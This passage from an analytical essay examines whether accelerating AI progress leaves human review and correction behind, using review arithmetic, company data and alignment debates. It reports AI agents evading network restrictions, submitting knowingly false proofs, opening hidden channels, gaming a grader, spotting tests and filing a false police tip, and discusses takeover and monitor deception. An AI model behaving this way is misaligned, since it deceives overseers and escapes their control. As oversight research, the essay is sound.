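|---|---|
| Today's pace, 1,000 reviewers | 520,000 |
| Ten times the pace, 1,000 reviewers | 52,000 |
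| Ten times the pace, 500 reviewers | 26,000 |
| Ten times the pace, 500 reviewers who learn half as much per hour | equivalent to 13,000 |

The losses multiply. Speed alone leaves a tenth of the original input, and all three together leave a fortieth.

The company would need 10,000 people reviewing for ten hours a week, or 2,500 reviewing for forty, to get back to 520,000 hours at ten times the pace. A rich company could conceivably do either, but the new reviewers would have to learn enough to be useful while the models kept changing. Slowing down would also help, although returning to today's pace with only 500 reviewers would bring back just 260,000 hours.

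Whether reviewers have enough hours depends on how much work they have to cover. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, gives the condition for proper review as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs, L is the time it takes to review one to the required depth, and C is the reviewer time available. Suppose a year's worth of progress produces 260,000 outputs that need two hours each, or 520,000 hours in total. With only 26,000 hours, reviewers can check one output in twenty properly or spend six minutes on each.

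The company could also let computers do more of the checking. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) gives the checked share of output as m + (1 − m)c, where m is the share of checking that a computer can do and c is the fraction of the rest that people cover. If computers can do 20 per cent and people cover half of the rest, 60 per cent of output is checked. In the imaginary company, c has fallen to 5 per cent, so 24 per cent is checked. At that level of c, computers would have to do about 58 per cent of the checking to bring the checked share back to 60 per cent.

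Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, doubt that more automatic checks would help as much as this arithmetic implies. A test establishes only that the code does what the test's author thought to specify, which may not be enough. Reviewers short of time tend to look at the passed tests instead of the code, so each new test may replace some direct inspection. Their argument is conceptual, with no data, and it would apply less to reviewers who used the time saved to read the difficult parts of the code.

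A company whose reviewers fell behind might not notice. *Flow-by-Flow* observes that institutions respond to the errors they detect, while undetected errors grow with volume. If reviewers catch 80 per cent of 1,000 errors, they catch 800 and miss 200. If output and errors then grow tenfold and reviewers catch only 8 per cent, they still catch 800 but miss 9,200. Someone watching the number of errors caught would think nothing had changed. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this condition oversight saturation and warns that it can set in long before any one system fails.

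### Volume before difficulty

Research on scalable oversight began with the problem of making good use of limited human oversight, as a 2016 definition reflects. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) contrast that definition with one from 2022 about supervising systems that may outperform people at the task. They argue that the volume of AI output could overwhelm reviewers long before experts become unable to understand it.

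The best evidence comes from a test of people who approve a coding agent's actions one by one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Only 13.6 per cent refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The commands were no harder to recognise later on, so difficulty can't explain the fall.

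The number of prompts in the session can't fully explain the approvals either, because five testers in six approved the command even near the start. They may have brought the habit from their ordinary work, or they may have cared less because the project was not their own. Anthropic was also arguing for an automatic check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, but its figures from real use are consistent with the test. Users reject 3 per cent of permission prompts and 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for approval. Plans may be wrong more often, but they also come up less often and give users a more natural point to stop and think.

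Rare faults make the problem of volume worse. During training, Claude Mythos Preview sometimes got round network restrictions and downloaded data that let it skip the task it was supposed to do. Any engineer would recognise this as cheating. Anthropic found attempts in about 0.05 per cent of training episodes, so someone reading at random would need to read about 9,200 episodes for a 99 per cent chance of seeing one. At fifteen minutes each, that is 2,300 hours, which even the depleted company in the example has time for. Clearly dishonest acts by earlier versions of the model turned up in fewer than 0.0002 per cent of its completions in internal use. For the same chance of seeing one of those, people would need to read at least 2.3 million completions. At a minute each, that is 38,000 hours, more than the example company's 26,000. Random sampling by people can therefore keep up with common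 faults at high speed, but not with rare ones, even if they are easy to recognise.

Chan and colleagues note that recent generations of AI have become harder to oversee. On hard mathematical problems, an early version of Mythos Preview knowingly submitted incorrect proofs that few reviewers could catch quickly. Harder outputs also take longer to review. In the terms of *Flow-by-Flow*, difficulty raises L and speed raises V, so reviewers can run out of time well before they reach an output they could never understand.

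### Fast with input, slow without it

AI progress can be fast without removing human decisions. Suppose a company produces a new generation of AI every month, and a committee has to approve each one before work on the next begins. The committee can easily fit in twelve decisions a year, so progress stays fast and humans still make the decisions. But those decisions may not amount to oversight. Romanchuk and Bondar distinguish authority, the right to decide, from capacity, the ability to form a justified understanding of the decision in the time available. The committee could keep all its authority but have very little capacity, and its approval would then be a formality.

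Anthropic has tried a gate of this kind. Before letting staff use Mythos Preview in internal tools that act on their own, it held the model back for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen sets of tests. Research leadership then reviewed the findings and approved the model for this use. The tests missed the most concerning behaviours, which the company saw only when it monitored the model in internal use. Many of the worst behaviours were rare, few people had access, and the short window led the testers to concentrate on blatant failures. The company still considers the exercise worthwhile and plans to repeat it, which is reasonable because a brief check can stop a model that fails blatantly.

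Giving a committee more time would let it see more, but would slow progress. Bodkin and colleagues propose building this delay into the rules. Independent auditors would pick pieces of research and question the people responsible, without AI help, and work on a piece would stop if nobody could explain it. If a quarter of all pieces would fail, 17 random audits would have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure, however much research there is. No leading company has tried this yet.

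Progress can also be slow without anybody examining it. At today's pace the imaginary company has 520,000 hours available, but managers could assign all of them to making the next model more capable. Achieved oversight would then be close to zero despite the high capacity for it. People already decline chances to review AI's work on a small scale. According to Anthropic, people start a quarter of interactive sessions with its coding agent in a mode that skips permission prompts. Anyone who wants to slow AI down for the sake of oversight therefore has to show that people would use the extra time to examine it.

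A large gain inside a single training run is harder to classify. If a three-month run yields five years' worth of progress at today's pace, the average pace is twenty times today's, and 1,000 reviewers have 26,000 hours for each year's worth of progress, the same as in the example where half of them had left. But if most of the gain comes in the last two weeks, the reviewers will have spent most of their hours on a much weaker system, and a committee that meets only between generations will see the new abilities only after they exist.

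Developers can reduce this problem by testing snapshots of a model during training. Anthropic added the 24-hour test because it saw very large gains in Mythos Preview before training had finished.

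## How much human involvement remains inside AI companies

Most of the published data on how people work inside AI companies comes from Anthropic. It shows that the company's staff now write very little of its code and that AI does a growing share of its research. No leading company publishes a measure of whether its staff still understand and control the work AI does, so that is harder to establish.

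### Who writes the code

Before Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, its models wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code staff merged into the company's codebase. By May 2026 they wrote more than 80 per cent, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. An October securities filing, reported by Infobae, put the share above 90 per cent in September. Bodkin and colleagues cite executives who say AI writes 80 per cent of OpenAI's code and 75 per cent of new code at Google.

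In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. For the third quarter, the filing gives a figure of more than 45 times. If both figures count code the same way, the code merged per engineer rose more than fivefold in about three months. A jump that large is better evidence of growth in agent-written code than of an equal gain in engineers' productivity. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

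Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed in an October 2025 post that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 per cent of committed code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of very little value. Some of the extra code is useful, but nobody would have written it without AI. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors to a thousandth of its previous level. The engineer in charge estimated that this would have taken a person four years, but Anthropic presents it as work that nobody would have got round to, so it did not save four years of anyone's time.

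The share of code that AI writes doesn't show how closely humans oversee it. If Claude writes 90 per cent of a company's code, engineers might spend the day reading its changes, or they might approve them unread.

The volume of code is more informative, because reading takes time. Suppose an engineer spent an hour a day in 2024 reading colleagues' changes, and that a line of code takes as long to read now as it did then. Reading the same proportion would take eight hours a day at eight times the volume, and 45 hours a day at 45 times. Even an engineer who spent only ten minutes a day would need seven and a half hours at 45 times the volume. Unless people now read much faster, or most of the new code needs no reading, they must be examining a smaller share of it than before. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change, including the code that people don't read.

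### Work that Claude "leads"

In September 2026 Anthropic published measurements that cover research as well as code, using a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. In August, Claude "led" about 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90 per cent of the work and fully autonomous in none of it.

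On this scale, AI leads a task if it completes most of it from start to finish after a high-level request, while a person "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". Bodkin and colleagues point out that this definition does not require the supervisor to understand the result. A researcher who studies every experiment and one who glances at the final chart would both count as supervising.

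Anthropic's own models produced the ratings. The company collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. The ratings could overstate AI's contribution if a researcher had steered the work in an unrecorded conversation, or understate it if a person had copied AI work into place. A straightforward check would be to ask the staff who did the tasks to rate a random sample of them.

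The rise from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months may also make the change look more abrupt than it was. If Claude was already doing slightly less than "most" of many kinds of task in February, a modest improvement would have pushed all of them past that threshold at about the same time. Progress could slow once the easier tasks had passed it. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining tasks will shift to Claude as readily as the first quarter of them did.

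The September measurements also cover the monitoring of AI agents. In August, agents at Anthropic made more than a billion decisions, and a system that checks actions before they happen blocked about one in 47,000. A second system examines finished work and marks about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks. People review about 50 of the highest-priority ones, or one in 2,000. Researchers also see what their own agents produce, so people look at more than these 50 transcripts. But 50 is a small number for an independent check on those researchers and their agents, and the value of that check depends on how well the automated systems choose which transcripts to pass on.

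OpenAI published a comparable report, *Research Acceleration*, in the same month. According to Bodkin and colleagues, it covers contributors' productivity, the pace of experiments, the use of coding agents across researchers and tasks, and how often agents succeed or need a person to intervene. Neither company has said what level of any of these measures would lead it to limit its use of AI. The rate of intervention comes closest to measuring oversight, but a person may intervene because they read the code and found a fault or just because the program crashed.

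### Surveys and outside checks

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, counting only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which excludes work like the 800 fixes. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, but finds it plausible that many of its technical staff do their core work several times faster.

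If Anthropic's employees really became four times more productive, progress should have sped up a great deal. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* compares the poll with another claim by Anthropic, that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it observed. The post's own guess is that progress would double if staff worked about five times faster, and in its interpretation a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project implies about eight. On either figure, a true fourfold gain would have had a large effect. The two claims could both be right if respondents were counting output, and if four times the output is worth much less than four times the speed on the steps that hold research up.

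METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May 2026, criticises an earlier survey of 16 staff, which was Anthropic's main evidence that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. Anthropic relied on the survey because the model had done so well on most of the company's autonomy tests that they were no longer very informative. The central question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent, so the result would have been the same whether all 16 put the chance at 40 per cent or at zero.

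Five of the 16 participants initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant and then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never answered the question directly. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but people may find it harder to give an alarming answer in a conversation than on a form. Staff could also read in the survey's title and introduction that the company would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and a heading described the capabilities as ones "we don't expect to see".

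METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a field of research. It had a further objection that would apply even to a perfect survey. If AI took over all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, progress could become massively faster while people kept control of the overall direction. Evidence that AI cannot replace researchers entirely is therefore weak evidence that the pace will stay manageable.

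In October, METR found that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled. According to Globaia, METR found that the gain came mainly from AI helping researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers spoke of "signs of life". People were therefore still doing or directing the most important work. But if they had spent the same number of hours on review as before, each unit of progress would have received about half as much review, even with the same people involved.

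Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment for the assessment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores indicated, which would make the recent rise look too steep, or that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

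Anthropic said it made the redactions because the evidence could help other developers move faster. Publishing the evidence might not settle the matter, because METR says that much of it has several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to combine them. METR's staff do not seem to have wanted to find an acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, they had not expected a substantial one, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

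The estimate matters under Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold of "dramatic acceleration". The company reaches it when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told prospective investors in November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's report that it already has. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company had crossed its early warning threshold with the models it had in mid-July, though the review agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

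### Loss of understanding

Some people inside the companies say they no longer follow the work. One Anthropic employee describes days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Another had not written any code for about five months. A third misses the small favours colleagues used to ask of one another, such as help getting a script to run, because they kept people aware of each other's work. Claude now does these things faster, but other colleagues no longer hear about them.

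Bodkin and colleagues quote similar accounts from OpenAI. The researcher Daniel Selsam says colleagues throughout the company increasingly depend on models "even to perceive the world", and that he barely looks at raw code. Another researcher, who posts as roon, says staff have to ask one copy of a model to read what another has written, and that people were still reading the code one or one and a half generations ago. In July 2026, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, described a series of steps in AI adoption. He placed Anthropic on the third, where people manage an automated process and step in only for exceptions. On the fourth, Claude starts most of the hundreds or thousands of agents.

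These accounts are good evidence that some capable researchers have lost track of their own projects, but nobody knows how typical those researchers are. Selsam was writing a statement about the risks of AI, and people who are comfortable with their work have less reason to post about it. However, Anthropic published the remark about having no idea, though it would have been natural for a company to leave it out.

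Randomized experiments can show whether AI causes this kind of loss, even though the people who rely most on AI in everyday work may be the ones who understood least to begin with. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) randomly assigned software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI assistance. The developers who used AI understood the concepts less well, were worse at reading code and finding bugs in it, and were not significantly faster on average.

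The experiments studied people learning something new, so they apply more directly to new employees and researchers moving into unfamiliar areas. They do not show that engineers will forget systems they already know. Anthropic says its staff now cover a broader range of work than before, which would put more of them in unfamiliar areas. Reviewers also need to read code and find faults, so if staff learn these skills less well, they could come to understand less from an hour of review.

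### Review in open-source projects

Companies do not publish records of their code review, but open-source AI projects do. Bodkin and colleagues analysed 2,135 code repositories from 224 organisations and compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in use, with the nine months to June 2026. In these projects, a contributor submits a change as a pull request, and other people can comment on individual lines before someone merges it. Earlier research found that participation in reviews predicts how many defects turn up after release.

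Regular contributors submitted nearly three times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as in early 2024. The share of pull requests that at least one other person reviewed hardly changed, at around 80 per cent for those without detectable AI use. It was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with AI use, but weighting projects by their number of contributors instead of pull requests removes that gap. But by June 2026, people were leaving 54 per cent fewer comments per thousand lines on changes without detectable AI use than in early 2024, and 64 per cent fewer on changes with it.

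Most of that apparent collapse in attention comes from the size of the code changes. The following averages, from the paper's monthly figures, cover pull requests that a person reviewed and exclude accounts that submit changes in bulk.

| | January–March 2024 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human comments per 1,000 lines | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Lines per pull request | 366 | 626 |
| Human comments per pull request | 1.45 | 1.14 |

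Comments per pull request fell by only about a fifth, while the average pull request grew by about 70 per cent. The total number of human comments roughly doubled, from about 54,000 to 108,000 a quarter, while the number of lines in reviewed changes more than quadrupled. The later data include more active repositories, which explains part of both increases. People were still reviewing code, but they were spreading their comments over far more of it. This is consistent with human input growing more slowly than the work it had to cover.

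Comments are an imperfect measure of attention. A reviewer can study a change closely and find nothing to say, and better code needs fewer comments. AI reviewers may already have raised the obvious points. The line counts also include files that a program generated or someone copied from another project, which few people would read anyway. Bodkin and colleagues call the decline only "suggestive" of reduced attention.

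The study's figures for bulk accounts are more worrying. It found 42 accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. These accounts produced about 5 per cent of merged pull requests in early 2024 and 15 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. People reviewed roughly half of these accounts' changes at the start of the period and a fifth by June 2026. In the projects that were active throughout, the rate fell less, to around 40 per cent. The study did not examine what the bulk accounts submitted, and some of it may have been routine updates that need little review. Leading AI companies also work differently from open-source projects, and may review their most important code more carefully. But if their agents submit work at a comparable rate, the companies face the same temptation to merge it without human review.

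### Choosing problems and judging results

Anthropic says that people are still better than AI at deciding which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. Its *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, is consistent with this. In a typical session, the person decided most of what to do and Claude decided most of how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew the subject well. However, these were ordinary users, and Anthropic's own researchers may delegate more.

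AI already does much better than people at some kinds of research work when people have set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run faster while still passing a set of correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast. By April 2026, Mythos Preview had made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. In a task like this, people only choose what to optimise and write the checks.

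There is some evidence that people's advantage in judgement is shrinking too. Anthropic looked through sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked out 129 moments when the researcher had gone down an unproductive path before getting back on track. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026.

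Anthropic's comparison used only moments when the researcher had made a poor choice, so a model could win often without having good judgement in general. The 51 per cent therefore does not mean that Opus 4.5 was as good as a researcher. A second researcher given the same moments would probably also have beaten the first more than half the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported the result as Claude matching human judgement 51 per cent of the time, which is a different claim. A fair comparison would also include moments when the researcher chose well, in the proportion that they occur.

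Anthropic acknowledges the bias and uses the test mainly to compare models, where the bias matters less because every model faces the same moments. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is some evidence of improvement, though with 129 moments each figure has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The test also depends on Claude judging Claude's suggestions fairly. If the judge gives higher scores to the way Claude models reason, and newer models reason more like the judge, scores could rise without any improvement in research judgement.

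People's remaining role could matter a great deal even if it took little of their time. If AI does everything except set the direction, a bad direction wastes all of that work. Anthropic considers this objection and replies that most progress in AI is incremental. Researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is now good at that. Anthropic adds that research taste may be one more ability that AI lacks for a time and then acquires. The reply is persuasive about speed, since AI can accelerate incremental work even if it never develops good taste. It is less reassuring about oversight, because people also learn that a model has gone wrong by seeing what breaks.

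The rate at which Anthropic's staff correct Claude, redirect it or take over from it while it works also fell steadily over the year to spring 2026. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude succeeded without needing correction in 76 per cent of sessions in May, up from about 26 per cent six months earlier. Claude judged these sessions as well. Anthropic takes the trend as a sign that the code works, and better models are probably the main cause. But corrections would also fall if people paid less attention and missed more mistakes. Randomly checking accepted work for defects would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

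Anthropic expects its engineers to stop writing code and only review it. It says human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if engineers can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. This bottleneck would slow development only while the company required a person to review the code.

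## Whether faster progress prevents the correction of mistakes

People at AI companies review a shrinking share of what their systems produce. That is dangerous only if the systems develop faults that people need to correct while capabilities are still rising. Developers already find and correct faults in every model they release, so the danger depends on which faults would remain if they had much less time to do this work.

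### The steps of correction

To correct a fault, somebody has to notice it, work out its cause, change the system and check that the change worked. More staff or computing power can shorten much of this work, but some of it still requires waiting.

How quickly people can notice a fault depends on whether it is rare or slow to develop. Suppose a fault appears on average λ times a month in each running copy of a system. If n copies run for t months, the chance that the fault never appears is e^(−λnt). Because only the product n × t matters, a thousand copies running for a day are as likely to show the fault as one copy running for nearly three years. A developer with enough computing power can therefore produce examples of a rare fault quickly, but people or software must still identify them.

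Running more copies of an AI agent does not reveal a mistake sooner if the mistake takes time to cause visible harm. If an agent writes a weakness into some software and nobody exploits it for two months, a thousand copies of the agent will produce a thousand programs that all look fine for two months. Developers can sometimes avoid the wait by simulating the consequences, for example by attacking the software themselves. It would be much harder to simulate how a hospital comes to depend on an AI system over a year.

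People outside the company often notice faults first, and they work at their own pace. Anthropic writes that current institutions rest on the assumption that oversight at human speed is enough.

It is harder to estimate how long diagnosis takes. Researchers can see that a model cheated on a test without knowing what in its training made cheating more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, describes current discussion of such questions as mostly qualitative. It introduces a way to measure how strongly different training pressures make a trait more or less common. If measurements like these work on the largest models, computers could do much of the diagnosis, and it could speed up along with the rest of AI research. Until then, diagnosis depends on someone having the right idea, and hiring more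 people does not reliably speed that up.

Developers can contain a fault much faster than they can remove it. In June 2026, OpenAI agents that were allowed to read the internet but not write to it found a way to post on an obscure German wiki. In about 18,000 posts, they pooled answers and shared ways around their restrictions. According to *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026), the activity plummeted a day after OpenAI found out. But stopping agents from using one wiki does not change whatever made them look for a channel. Another group of agents later used a package manager, a tool for installing software, as a hidden channel before breaking into the AI company Hugging Face. To remove the tendency, a developer has to train the model further or, if the cause lies in its initial training, spend months training it again from the start.

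Checking a repair can take as long as noticing the fault did. To be 95 per cent confident that a fault now occurs in fewer than one case in N, a developer needs about 3N cases without it. Many copies of the AI can run those cases in parallel. But if the fault took two months to appear, nobody can be sure that it has gone until another two months have passed.

Suppose a company takes two months to notice a fault in a model, one month to diagnose it, two weeks to fix it and two weeks to check the repair, or four months in all. If AI makes diagnosis and repair ten times faster but doesn't speed up the other two steps, the total falls only to about 2.7 months. If AI progress also becomes ten times faster, more than two years of progress at today's pace would happen in that time. A company that produced a new generation of models every month would have built at least two successors with the faulty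 model's help before it finished correcting the fault.

### Detection delay

Detection delay is the time between an AI system's mistake or misbehaviour and people noticing it. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune reported that Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, which the police called "unacceptable".

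The time horizons of leading models double about every 3.6 months, so they would have grown by a factor of 2^(2/3.6), or about 1.5, in those two months. The table shows what the same delay would mean at faster rates of progress. All rows except the first are illustrative.

| Pace of progress | Growth in time horizons over two months | Delay that would limit growth to 1.5-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 1.5-fold | 2 months |
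| Twice today's | 2.2-fold | 1 month |
| Three times today's | 3.2-fold | 20 days |
| Ten times today's | 47-fold | 6 days |

In the last row, the model could handle 27-hour tasks when the mistake happened. By the time anybody knew about it, the model's successors would be able to handle tasks of about 1,270 hours, or seven months of full-time work. Lessons from the older model might not apply to them.

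The false tip did little harm because the police site marked it as spam. The two months include the time Anthropic took to report it, so the detection delay may have been shorter. A model's time horizon is also only loosely related to how much damage it could do. The calculation still shows how much faster people would have to notice mistakes just to stay as far behind as they are now.

Correcting mistakes could sometimes take little effort. Google DeepMind's *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (2026) describes a simulated research conference where 100 AI agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, were given 71 mathematical conjectures to prove. The agents could post on a public board, message one another and read every accepted proof in a shared library. Their instructions forbade cheating, but only the automatic grader enforced the rule.

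In the first 57 minutes the agents solved 37 problems honestly. Then one of them found a flaw in the grader that let it pass off a trivial statement as a proof of the real conjecture. The system put each accepted proof into the library, where other agents could copy the trick. Within 27 minutes the grader had accepted fake proofs for all 34 remaining problems.

Nine per cent of the agents used the flaw readily, and another 5 per cent did so after first refusing. One of these wrote that the threat of punishment now looked like a bluff. About a quarter objected by warning others, proposing repairs to the grader or stopping work in protest. Some also sent complaints through what they believed was a line to the organisers. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, nobody monitored that line during the run, and the researchers read the complaints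 afterwards.

Most of the detection delay here came from how the researchers set up the run. They were studying collaboration and had no particular reason to watch for cheating. The problem was easy to understand and some agents had described it clearly, so an automatic pause after the first few complaints might have been enough. But even an attentive person would have had little time to act. Everything looked normal for nearly an hour, and if the false proofs then arrived at a steady rate, someone would have had to read a complaint, believe it and stop the run within about 13 minutes to prevent half of them.

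Noticing a fault early helps only if whoever notices it can act on it. The objectors could not stop the cheating either, because they had no way to dispute a proof or remove it from the library.

### What weaker systems can teach

Most AI failures so far have been survivable, and developers have learned from them. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, insulted and threatened users. Microsoft restricted it within days, and later chatbots have rarely behaved that way. People who expect a gradual takeoff think developers can keep learning from failures like this. They expect that no single release will decide the outcome, that AI systems will take on responsibility a little at a time, and that developers will fix each version's problems in the next.

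Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research has a more specific argument for learning from weaker systems. An AI takeover requires a system that is both inclined to attempt one and able to succeed, and there is no strong reason to expect the inclination and the ability to appear at the same level of capability. If systems begin to plot long before they could succeed, developers can catch them at it and test remedies. If systems become able to take over long before they are inclined to, developers will have very capable assistants that are not plotting against them. The situation is dangerous when the inclination and the ability arrive close together.

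Faster progress makes that case more likely because it shortens the time between any two levels of capability. Suppose systems begin to plot when their time horizon is still four doublings short of what they would need to succeed. At today's pace, developers would have more than 14 months to study the problem. At ten times that pace, they would have about six weeks, less than the 2.7 months the company in the invented example needed to correct one fault.

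Even if AI progress is gradual, people may not use the time to correct mistakes. As companies and governments come to rely on AI systems, switching those systems off becomes more disruptive, and there may be no obvious moment to stop. Society could then lose the ability to correct them even though their faults are visible.

### One chance

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, doubts that developers can learn enough from weaker systems. It argues in *The Problem* that many of the alignment problems that matter for superintelligence do not naturally appear in systems too weak to be dangerous, so developers will have to solve them on the "first critical try". A try is critical if the system could take over if it were misaligned, in which case nobody could learn from the failure. MIRI also argues that a capable system pursuing the wrong goal would have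 a reason to resist any change to that goal, since the change would make the goal less likely to be achieved. Developers may then be unable to carry out the third step of correction, changing the system.

MIRI also cites Sydney, but as a case where the public saw what lay beneath a model's apparent obedience. It argues that developers need a long process of trial and error to produce that appearance. If training mostly changes surface behaviour, a long record of corrected chatbots is weak evidence that developers can control what a much more capable system pursues.

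Yudkowsky compares developing AI to raising a dragon in a city. The keepers can learn from the young dragon, but they must apply those lessons for the first time to an adult that can burn the city down. He argues that this problem is the same whether the dragon takes a day or ten years to grow up, and even if there are a hundred dragons with different owners.

Christiano agrees that developers have to get the first critical try right. But he thinks Yudkowsky often moves from this to the much stronger claim that developers can learn nothing about that try from earlier experiments and failures. Engineers regularly rely on tests that differ from actual use. Carmakers crash a few cars to learn about the rest, and the results carry over well because the cars are nearly identical. Satellite makers cannot reproduce several years in orbit on the ground, and many satellites work the first time, but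 many fail.

Unlike cars and satellites, an AI system may also recognise a test and behave differently in it. One of the agents that objected to cheating in DeepMind's conference also wrote that somebody had planted the problems to test its alignment, so its objection is weaker evidence of how it would act if it saw no sign of a test. Developers can try to build tests that a model cannot tell from a real opportunity, but this gets harder as models get better at recognising tests.

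In a 2022 essay on the "sharp left turn", Nate Soares of MIRI gave a reason to expect the lessons from weak systems to fail. Soares argued that at some point an AI system's abilities will start to generalise far beyond its training tasks, while the properties that made it well behaved in training will not, because the two receive different feedback. A system that reasons badly about engineering builds things that break, and those failures push it towards better reasoning. Nothing similar pushes it towards the goals its developers intended, because it can pursue a slightly wrong goal with complete success. Soares's precedent is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, and it produced a general intelligence that could reach the Moon, but it did not make passing on genes people's overriding goal, as the invention of contraception shows.

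A sharp left turn could happen within a single training run. This would be the worst case for correcting mistakes, because the evidence gathered before the turn would come from a system that worked quite differently.

The evolutionary precedent is weaker than it looks, however, because developers can inspect AI systems, notice that their goals are drifting and adjust the process, which no one could do during human evolution. Shlegeris adds that machine learning does not usually produce many large changes at once. If progress is gradual, the differences between a safe system and a dangerous one might arrive one at a time.

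Yudkowsky replies with a rough calculation that assumes people do nearly everything right. He supposes that 24 things change between the systems that cannot take over and the ones that can. Early signs reveal 12 of the changes, researchers think of another six and test for them, and the last six come as a surprise. Two thirds of the safety measures still work after the surprise and one third fail, which Yudkowsky considers fatal.

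Whether losing some safety measures is fatal depends on how many of them developers need. Suppose there are six measures, each with an independent two-thirds chance of surviving. If each guards against a different danger, developers need all six, and the chance that all six survive is about 9 per cent. If the measures are six monitors, any one of which can shut the system down, developers need only one, and the chance that at least one survives is 99.9 per cent. The second figure is too optimistic, because the failures would not be independent. A system capable enough to deceive one monitor might deceive the others in the same way.

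Experience so far can support either view. Models keep finding new ways to cheat as they improve, which suggests that earlier corrections did little to change the underlying tendency to cheat. But researchers predicted this kind of cheating for many years and then observed it in fairly weak systems, so it is a poor example of a danger that appears without warning.

If the one-chance argument is right, a slow takeoff also ends in a critical try, and more years with harmless systems would not supply the missing experience. Christiano and Shlegeris expect to learn a lot from those systems, so for them, having fewer years would be a serious loss. People who are more pessimistic about trial and error therefore have less reason to care how fast a takeoff is, at least for correcting mistakes.

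### Hidden problems

The alignment researcher John Wentworth also thinks that a slow takeoff would not make alignment much easier. In his view, the hard parts of the problem are those where it is not obvious that anything is wrong, and people cannot correct mistakes they do not notice, however much time they have.

One reply is that "not obvious" is a matter of degree. Some faults will escape a few weeks of determined testing but not a year, and a larger community with more time will find more of them. Wentworth answered with a toy model in which this is true but extra time still achieves little.

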